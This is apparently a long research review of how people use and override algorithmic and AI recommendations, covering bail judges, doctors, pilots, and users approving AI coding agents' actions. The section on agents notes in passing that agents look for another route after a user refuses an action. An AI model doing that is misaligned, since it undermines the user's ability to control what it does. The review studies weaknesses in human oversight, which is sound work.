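### Bail judges in Kentucky

To test whether a recommendation affects decisions beyond the information it conveys, researchers need a case where the recommendations changed and the information didn't. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found one in Kentucky. The state used a checklist to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. It gave points for things like earlier missed court dates, with 0–5 points counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. This was far simpler than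 most systems now called AI. An officer phoned the judge with details of the case, which could include the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could already hear the risk level, so if recommendations only conveyed predictions, the law should have had little effect.

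Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, this share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. She also compared defendants just either side of the cut-off, since a person who scores 13 is almost the same as one who scores 14. Among these defendants, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

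The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the increase could therefore come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She concluded that they had used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. Release without money bail rose by about 15 points even among people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a checklist.

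Effort can't explain much of this, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", and judges often did. If the share released without a money requirement rose 15 points from 31%, judges still required money from roughly half of the people whom the law recommended releasing without it.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges. In her model, a judge worries about mistakes that the public can see, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. When the law recommended the release, some of the blame moves to the legislature. McLaughlin and Spiess increase the penalty for contradicting a recommendation, whereas Albright reduces the penalty for being wrong while following one, but the effect on the judge is similar. In the example above, reducing the penalty for a harmful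 release from 1 to two thirds also raises the threshold for detention from 0.5 to 0.6.

Her data show that the recommendations did more than pass on predictions, but they don't show that fear of blame was the reason judges followed them. Kentucky's recommendation came from elected legislators, so judges may have taken it as a sign of what the legislature wanted, much as employees may have read the 3% savings rate as advice from their company.

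According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing a competitive partisan election become much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their decisions return to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by released defendants hardly changes. This fits the idea that judges follow a detention recommendation when blame for a visible mistake would hurt them most. But a nervous judge might detain more people before an election even without software, so the pattern doesn't show how much the recommendation added.

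Albright also reports that when US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their software, the release rate fell by 50%, although the predictions changed at the same time. Albright describes an older study of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines too, in which recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed. These mistakes contained no information about the crime, so the study is good evidence that a recommendation can have an effect of its own, although judges who didn't notice the mistakes would have thought the recommendations informative.

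These shifts in decisions don't always change much for the people concerned. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that reforms using risk assessments had little or no effect on incarceration. The tools recommended much less incarceration, but judges varied enormously in how closely they followed them. One reason the two Kentucky results can both be true is that defendants who can pay money bail go home whether or not a judge requires it, so judges can change many bail decisions without changing the jail population very much.

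### How much evidence people ask for

A suggestion may also change how much evidence a person wants before agreeing to something, even if nobody will blame her. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this with 290 people recruited online in Britain. Participants saw sets of 16 words that included misleading clues and decided whether a particular theme, such as a hidden category, was present. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and ten without.

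One group worked without AI. Another received a yes-or-no recommendation, and two more received a recommendation with either an explanation or a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance with GPT-4 and set them to be right 70% of the time.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. To see what lay behind it, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell true from false from how much evidence she demands before saying yes. With *H* as the share of real themes a person spots and *F* as the share of false ones she accepts, the two measures are

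*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½·[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A higher *c* means that the person wants more evidence, and a *c* of zero means she leans neither way.

People without AI were strict, with an estimated *c* of 1.16. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, *c* was 0.09 lower than in the group without AI, but the difference was not significant. *d*′ did not differ significantly between the groups.

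If *c* dropped from 1.16 to 0.82, a person whose *d*′ is 1 would spot about 37% of real themes instead of 25% and accept about 9% of false ones instead of 5%. Her mistakes would be different, but her overall accuracy would change little. If she were matching suspects to evidence instead of identifying themes, the number of false accusations would nearly double.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but "bias" may be too strong a word. The participants who worked without AI were already far from neutral, so the recommendations moved people towards the middle. Whether that is good depends on which mistake is worse. The advantage of exploring evidence without a recommendation is uncertain, because a difference of 0.09 isn't far from one of 0.19 when each has a standard error of 0.06. Exploring the evidence also took longer, 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

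Knowing more about the task made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones but did not change their threshold for accepting one. Benk and Miller infer that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the finding is weak evidence about radiologists or judges.

The experiment also doesn't test the model of costly disagreement directly. That model predicts a higher threshold after one recommendation and a lower one after the other, but Benk and Miller measured a general lowering. Studies that vary when people see the recommendation come closer to a direct test. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two in which people followed the same recommendation more often if they saw it before forming their own view. The information is the same in either order, so something other than the information must cause the extra agreement.

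### When people push back

People sometimes resist a suggestion because it seems to limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, looked for reactance in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. They trained an AI on earlier players' choices to predict how much each new player would give.

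Players who saw the prediction before choosing gave less than players who didn't. In another group, an earlier participant acted as overseer and decided whether to pass the prediction on. Players gave least when the overseer deliberately withheld it.

This is weak evidence about AI suggestions at work. The AI predicted what a player would do and didn't recommend anything. A player who saw a low prediction and gave little was doing what the AI expected, so giving less doesn't always mean defying the prediction. Players whose overseer withheld the prediction never saw it, so they probably reacted to the overseer's decision.

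Still, the result raises a problem for the proposal to withhold recommendations in unclear cases. Reviewers may resent knowing that someone has kept a recommendation from them. They might mind less if the software withheld it under a fixed rule than if a colleague chose to, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

### Alerts and prefilled answers

The form of a suggestion determines which answer takes the least effort. Suppose a doctor orders a drug, and a pop-up warns her that the dose is too high. If she dismisses the warning, her own order goes through. Now suppose the software fills in the lower dose before she starts, and she only has to sign. A doctor in a hurry will override the advice in the first case and accept it in the second, although the advice is the same and she pays equally little attention to it.

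Doctors may reject many alerts and accept many prefilled orders because in both cases that is the quickest click. Their rates of agreement therefore don't show whether they trust the software.

People also stop responding to alerts when there are too many. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites a finding that even a small number of bad sepsis predictions can wear out clinicians' attention. A widely used system can produce far more than a small number, as the Epic Sepsis Model did.

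Raji and Liu argue that a person's willingness to follow software can change, and they model three possible causes. A judge may follow recommendations more if she sees them in most of her cases, because she wants to treat defendants consistently. She may follow them less if the software labels too many people high risk, since she can only act on so many warnings. She may also follow them less after seeing the software make mistakes.

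In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. If she ignored the scores to treat everyone alike, the trial would underestimate how much they would influence her decisions if she saw them in every case. Raji and Liu support this with simulations based on the trial's data, but the simulations don't show that the judge ignored the scores.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

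AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands on a computer, and many ask the user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user, who wants the agent to finish her task, is then also supposed to guard against its mistakes.

This makes the default hard to identify. Formally it is refusal, because the agent waits until the user agrees. But a user who doesn't agree gets no work done, so pressing "approve" is the easiest way to get what she came for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. (Claude Code is the company's agent for programmers.)

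Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

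Anthropic published these numbers to support a change in its own product, and the test may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, and a programmer working on her own project might read more carefully. The decline within a session is harder to explain this way, because the environment was equally artificial at the start.

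The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan comes once, describes the work in ordinary language and is easy to change. The 39% shows that users are willing to refuse, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, since they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Some approval requests give the user almost nothing to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and a user who sees only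 the command can't learn what that is by paying more attention.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reaches a similar conclusion about repeated approval. Participants described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time. Agents also look for another route after a refusal, so refusing once may not stop the action.

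The longest record of this kind comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents proposed to shared software projects. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the tenth of reviews they did with the most experience than in the tenth they did with the least. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, although the proposed changes were no smaller. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so a general relaxation of standards is an unlikely cause.

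The rise is not necessarily a mistake. Reviewers might have learned that a particular agent's work was usually sound, and the size of a change is only a rough guide to how hard it is to check. Researchers would have to count the errors in the approved code to find out. But in the record, reviewers who approve more also inspect less, so they would be less likely to notice if the agent got worse.

Mitchell and colleagues think tired users are only part of the problem. They extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that today's agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires. An agent also produces long records of its reasoning, tool use and intermediate results faster than a person can read them, yet the user must anticipate what its next step could break. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation, so it gives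 reason for concern but is weaker evidence of how much harm agents do.

### From approval to veto

Many users have stopped approving each action. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything.

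In August 2026 the company made this kind of delegation the default for most individual and team subscribers. Unless the user has already chosen another default, new sessions run in "auto mode", where a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Users can still watch and interrupt, but their role has shifted from approval to veto, even if they never opened the settings.

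In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. This comparison leaves out how often the check blocks harmless commands, which the break-even rule also requires. Anthropic also reports that among real sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The company didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so part of the gap may come from who chose each mode and for what work.

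*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests two hypotheses for later studies: developers read an agent's approval requests less closely when they also watch its output and interrupt it when necessary, and they read the requests less closely as the number grows. If the first is right, adding a veto, such as the power to interrupt the agent, could weaken an approval step, because each check gives the user a reason to be less careful with the other.

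The paper proposes letting low-risk actions go ahead, asking about risky ones and forbidding some entirely. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers did badly at spotting dangerous commands, but they saw them among dozens of routine requests. The study didn't test whether people who receive only a few requests a day read them properly, though the fall from 17% to 5% within a session suggests they would do somewhat better.

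## Can people spot a wrong suggestion and reject it?

Researchers usually test whether people catch an AI's mistakes by planting some, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Psychologists did the same in flight simulators in the 1990s, using a simple program that showed the pilot which button to press.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on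 a map, which happened 100 times.

Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed twelve times. Six times it gave no alert when the gauges or the map showed that the students needed to act, and six times it made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

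Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Only the omission errors have a comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events where it worked (94% against 82%). But a student who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 right. The students responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events where it failed, but went wrong on about five of the 88 where it worked, so their review added almost nothing.

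The students didn't overrate the aid, at least when asked afterwards. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions had been right, when 94% were. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types. This is only a correlation among 39 people, and a student who had stopped watching the gauges might well say afterwards that the aid was responsible for them.

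Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, and then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. The magazine doesn't say how many pilots took part.

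Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students, who used the same simulator alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either type of error, and neither did the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no clear effect. Students who heard an explanation of the two types of error and how to avoid them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because only a wrong instruction gives a person something to check.

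### An AI that gets worse

The flight aid was about as reliable at the end as at the beginning, but a medical AI can deteriorate while doctors are using it, for example because of a technical fault or because the patients no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice.

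The 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and 40% were junior doctors still working under supervision. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had set its answers by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

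Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others listened first, recorded a classification and their confidence in it, and could change it after seeing the AI's answer. Making people commit to a judgement first is a form of cognitive forcing, which researchers have proposed as a remedy for automation bias. It also let Schlicker and colleagues measure how well these 24 people did without help.

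Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder sounds don't explain the fall, because the researchers had chosen sounds of similar difficulty for each block, and the unassisted classifications showed no significant change over the four blocks. Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected it. They therefore rejected 58% of these wrong suggestions and accepted 42%.

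Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful review: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the last three blocks, participants beat the AI but did worse than people judging unassisted. The AI was always wrong in those blocks, so any correct answer would beat it, and the second standard matters more there. In the first block, participants missed the first standard, reaching only 81% accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time. They must have overturned at least 9% of its correct suggestions, even if they always accepted the one wrong suggestion.

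### Noticing the decline

After the experiment, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 37.5% said it had got worse.

Few people noticed when the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. The published procedure includes no feedback, so participants could only notice how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a participant classifies 80% of sounds correctly by herself, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, their answers differ on 26% of the sounds (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). When it is always wrong, they differ on 80%. She can see that disagreements have become much more common, but she can't tell whether she or the AI is making the mistakes.

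Many participants seem to have doubted their own judgement. Those who judged first lost confidence in their unassisted answers, although these were as accurate as before, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Average trust dropped only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale over the whole experiment. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI, though they say this needs further testing. Bainbridge's plant operators were in a similar position when they had to check a computer that did the job better than they did.

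Recording an answer before seeing the AI's did not help participants reject wrong suggestions. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every sound, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it isn't good evidence that answering first does harm. The result does suggest that writing down an answer is little protection if the person then doubts it.

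The experiment can't show exactly why accuracy fell in the last block, because the AI's failure and the mismatched pictures both occurred in that block. Every participant also went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Doctors normally know much more about a patient than a heart sound, an age group and a sex.

### Wrong advice to radiologists and physicians

In the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues found that when the suggestion was wrong, beginners chose the correct category about 20% of the time and very experienced radiologists about 45%. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, much closer to the beginners than to the very experienced radiologists.

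Dratsch and colleagues concluded that all radiologists can be subject to automation bias, although the radiologists never graded the same mammograms without a suggestion.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, has the same gap. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of them consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

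Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

This result doesn't necessarily show automation bias. Both groups could consult ChatGPT, so the trial compares good information with bad information. A physician who carefully checks all the evidence may still find a well-written false argument convincing, which would also lower her score. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

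*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports an experiment that supports this objection. Researchers gave radiologists and other physicians correct or incorrect advice about chest X-rays and said it came from either an AI or a fellow radiologist. Incorrect advice misled the physicians whichever source they believed it came from, and it had a larger effect on those with less expertise in reading X-rays. So people may be susceptible to wrong advice in general, not specifically to automated advice.

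When physicians accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI, the remedy depends on why they accepted it. If they didn't check it, a hospital could give them more time or make them look at the evidence first. If they checked it and were persuaded anyway, they need more knowledge or better evidence.

It would help to separate these explanations if we knew how well people do without the suggestion and how closely they look at the evidence with it. In the flight simulator, students with the aid missed events it didn't announce, even though it had given them no false argument, and students without the aid hardly missed any. Researchers have used eye-tracking in mammography to measure how closely people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the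 AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. This is closer to what people usually mean by automation bias, although a radiologist who believes the AI is good has some reason to spend less time on an image it has cleared.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline. According to the review, correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though that figure must refer to the odds unless the participants were right less than 10% of the time to begin with. The advice strongly influenced decisions in both directions, so a rule that made these professionals ignore the AI would also have deprived them of the benefit of its correct recommendations.

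### Learning from what happens to patients

A doctor may also spot a wrong suggestion later, when she sees what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from such results. They recruited doctors online and had them treat 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

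The classification did not predict which patients the drug would help. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 − 20), but the doctors gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

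In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero.

By following the label, the doctors also saw less of the evidence against it. A doctor who treats 78% of 30 patients leaves only six or seven untreated, too few to judge well how many would have recovered without the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation, because doctors in the other group treated about 11 patients and left about 19 untreated, a much better comparison, and still thought the drug worked moderately well.

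Some of the doctors' behaviour was reasonable. The label was their only information at the start, since they knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have been sensibly deferring to a system in an unfamiliar situation. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend this way, because the doctors gave them after seeing 60 results. The experiments also had no comparison group without AI labels. People often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover by themselves, so the AI probably isn't responsible for all of the overrating in the second experiment. It is more clearly responsible for the 20-point gap between the two groups of patients, since they differed only in the label.

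The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. Doctors' training gave them no obvious protection, perhaps because the disease was invented and they had no medical knowledge to apply.

### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject an AI's suggestions, even correct ones. Participants in the heart-sound experiment overturned many correct answers in the first block, when they would have done better by following the AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians must have disregarded many of its useful answers or never asked for them. This is the only such trial of open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases, so it is hard to know how common this is.

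*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that measured both mistakes, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting correct ones, in the same people. In the study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation in 21 written cases, of which ten had correct recommendations and eleven had wrong ones. After each case, the participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

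Participants rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones. Their judgement was of some use, since they made the right choice in 66% of cases and would have been right in only 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true rates may be slightly different.

By the break-even rule, it is easy to improve on an AI that is wrong more than half the time, so this result is weak evidence that human review works. With an AI that was right in 95% of cases, participants with the same two rates would have lowered accuracy to about 82%. They might have rejected fewer correct recommendations from a better system, but the pilot study can't show this.

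The participants also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, before they knew which were which, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make the final diagnosis, and Choudhury and colleagues weren't trying to test their diagnostic skill. A doctor might act more readily on the same doubt.

### Easy and difficult checks

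The results vary so much partly because some suggestions are much easier to check than others. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave 175 university students the easy task of classifying pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An imaginary AI offered a label for each of 60 pictures and was always wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. The students got between 13% and 29% of those ten wrong, depending on what the researchers had told them about the AI, so they rejected most of the bad advice.

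| Study | Task | How often the AI failed | Wrong answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Flight simulator | 12 of 100 events | 65% after a wrong instruction, 41% after silence |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Grading mammograms | 12 of the last 40 | About 55–80%, depending on experience |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Judging recommendations in written cases | 11 of 21 | 50% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Classifying heart sounds | 10 of 10 | 42% |
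| Vicente and Matute | Finding the more common colour | 10 of 60 | 13–29%, depending on what people were told |

The last column doesn't isolate the AI's influence, because people also make mistakes without it. A radiologist choosing among several neighbouring categories can be wrong in more ways than someone choosing between two answers. Still, the lowest error rates come from the task where a person can check the suggestion at a glance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that likewise found that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to confirm independently.

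The flight simulator study doesn't fit this pattern, because a gauge is easy to read and the students still followed 65% of the wrong instructions. But they were busy with the joystick and had to look away from the target to check a gauge. Whether people check probably depends on how much effort it takes at that moment, and a busy person may skip even a check that is normally easy.

### What people know about the AI's accuracy

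Students in Vicente and Matute's experiment saw different descriptions of the same AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong and made errors on 13% of the ten misleading pictures. Another read that 80% were correct and made errors on 20%. A third read nothing about its accuracy and made errors on 29%. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of those ten pictures. The experiment shows that telling people how often an AI is wrong can help, but it doesn't show that this works better than telling them how often it is correct.

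The group that received no information also estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when it was really 17%, but still followed more of its bad advice than any other group. The flight students also knew that their aid could be wrong. To reject a wrong suggestion, people have to know that this particular one is wrong. They can't learn that from an overall error rate, though it can give them a reason to check.

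In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can make mistakes also reduced the influence of the biased advice. In a third, students who received both the warning and the AI's suggestions still made more errors than students who worked without AI.

Some of the influence also lasted after the AI was gone. When the students in the first experiment classified more pictures without suggestions, they still misjudged between 7% and 19% of the kind the AI had got wrong. They misjudged no more than 5% of the equally difficult pictures with the colours reversed.

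Telling people that an AI is accurate can have the opposite effect to a warning. The heart-sound participants had read that their AI was 96% accurate, which may explain why their trust barely fell as it failed. If a hospital praises a system's test results when introducing it, staff may be slower to notice when the system fails.

### How much experience helps

The evidence on whether experience helps looks contradictory. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and physicians who knew more about X-rays were less easily misled. But doctors did no better than internet users with the invented disease, and accounting for work experience did not change the results of the heart-sound experiment.

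These findings are consistent if experience helps only when it gives people their own way to check a case. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can see that a suggested category doesn't match the image, but no amount of practice can teach a doctor who should respond to a fictitious drug. The heart-sound experiment used real sounds, but its participants came from many specialties and on average rated their own listening skill as middling, so years of work may have been a poor measure of their skill at this task. The experiment was also small, and only 11 of its 48 participants were experienced doctors.

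Organisations often choose reviewers for their seniority, when they need people who are good at the specific judgement the AI is making.

### Planted errors and real ones

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital or a court would tolerate. This could make people look better at catching errors than they are, because someone who has just seen several errors has reason to watch for the next one. The flight aid is closer to ordinary use. It gave wrong instructions in only six of 100 events, and its users followed most of the wrong ones.

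Researchers also tend to let people build up some trust before the errors begin. In the mammography experiment the first ten suggestions were correct, and in Choudhury and colleagues' study the first four were. Vicente and Matute kept the misleading pictures out of the first ten so that nobody would form a bad first impression of the AI. They cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed it less. These results therefore apply best to a reviewer who relies on a system that has mostly worked. Someone who sees obviously wrong suggestions at the start may reject too many of the later ones.

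Other laboratory conditions could make participants worse or better at rejecting wrong suggestions than they would be at work. Accepting a wrong suggestion harms no patient, so they may be less careful. They also usually have less information, and a doctor who knows a patient's history can catch an error that the heart sound alone doesn't reveal. On the other hand, participants do a single task without interruptions, and some can replay a recording as often as they like, which few clinics offer.

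Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Researchers who plant a mistake usually make sure that the evidence contradicts it, because they need a clear right answer. A real system probably makes many of its mistakes on unclear cases, where people also struggle. Reviewers would then find real errors harder to catch than planted ones, even if they paid the same attention to both.

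## Do real-world overrides improve decisions?

A court or child-protection office can count how often its staff override the software, but it can't easily tell whether they should have. Unlike researchers who plant mistakes in an experiment, it usually doesn't know which suggestions were wrong. Bail judges in one large American city went against the software in 18% of cases, and staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania rejected about a third of their software's strongest warnings.

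### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose software recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge releases 80 and detains 20. Eight of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. Her overrides could have prevented anywhere from 0 to 20 other defendants from doing the same. If the number is 0, she jailed 20 people needlessly. The court will never find out the number, just as a firm never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

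Guessing the missing outcomes doesn't help much. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried both extreme assumptions on the records of 62 bail judges. The share of judges who did worse than the software was 0% under one assumption and 98% under the other.

### Bail judges and a points system

The three economists then found a better way to fill the gap. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's software was a points system much like Kentucky's. It used factors such as age and earlier arrests to score each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and it recommended detention for everyone who scored 6, about 16% of cases.

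Judges could override it for any reason, and usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. They released 54% of the people whom the software recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. (A defendant who couldn't pay the bail that the judge set counts as detained.)

A judge may override the software because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second reason involves a prediction that can be better or worse than the software's. Comparing misconduct rates directly would mix the two up, because a lenient judge normally releases riskier people even if she is very good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest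 risk scores would have behaved. The measure is

Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(software at the judge's release rate)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. A positive Δ means that her departures from the software's ranking made her decisions less accurate.

The second term includes people whom the judge detained, so the economists had to estimate it. The court assigned judges by shift, so judges working at similar times saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, one judge might release three quarters and another nearly all. If a judge released everyone in the group, all their outcomes would be observed, and their misconduct rate could be used as an estimate for the whole group. Where no judge reached 100%, the economists drew a line through the judges' release rates and misconduct rates and extended it to 100%. They repeated this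 for many cut-off scores to estimate the misconduct rate that would result from following the software at each release rate.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software, with a standard error of six percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Using the software at the same release rates would have avoided roughly 300 incidents a year.

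About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. Another 10% of judges beat the software.

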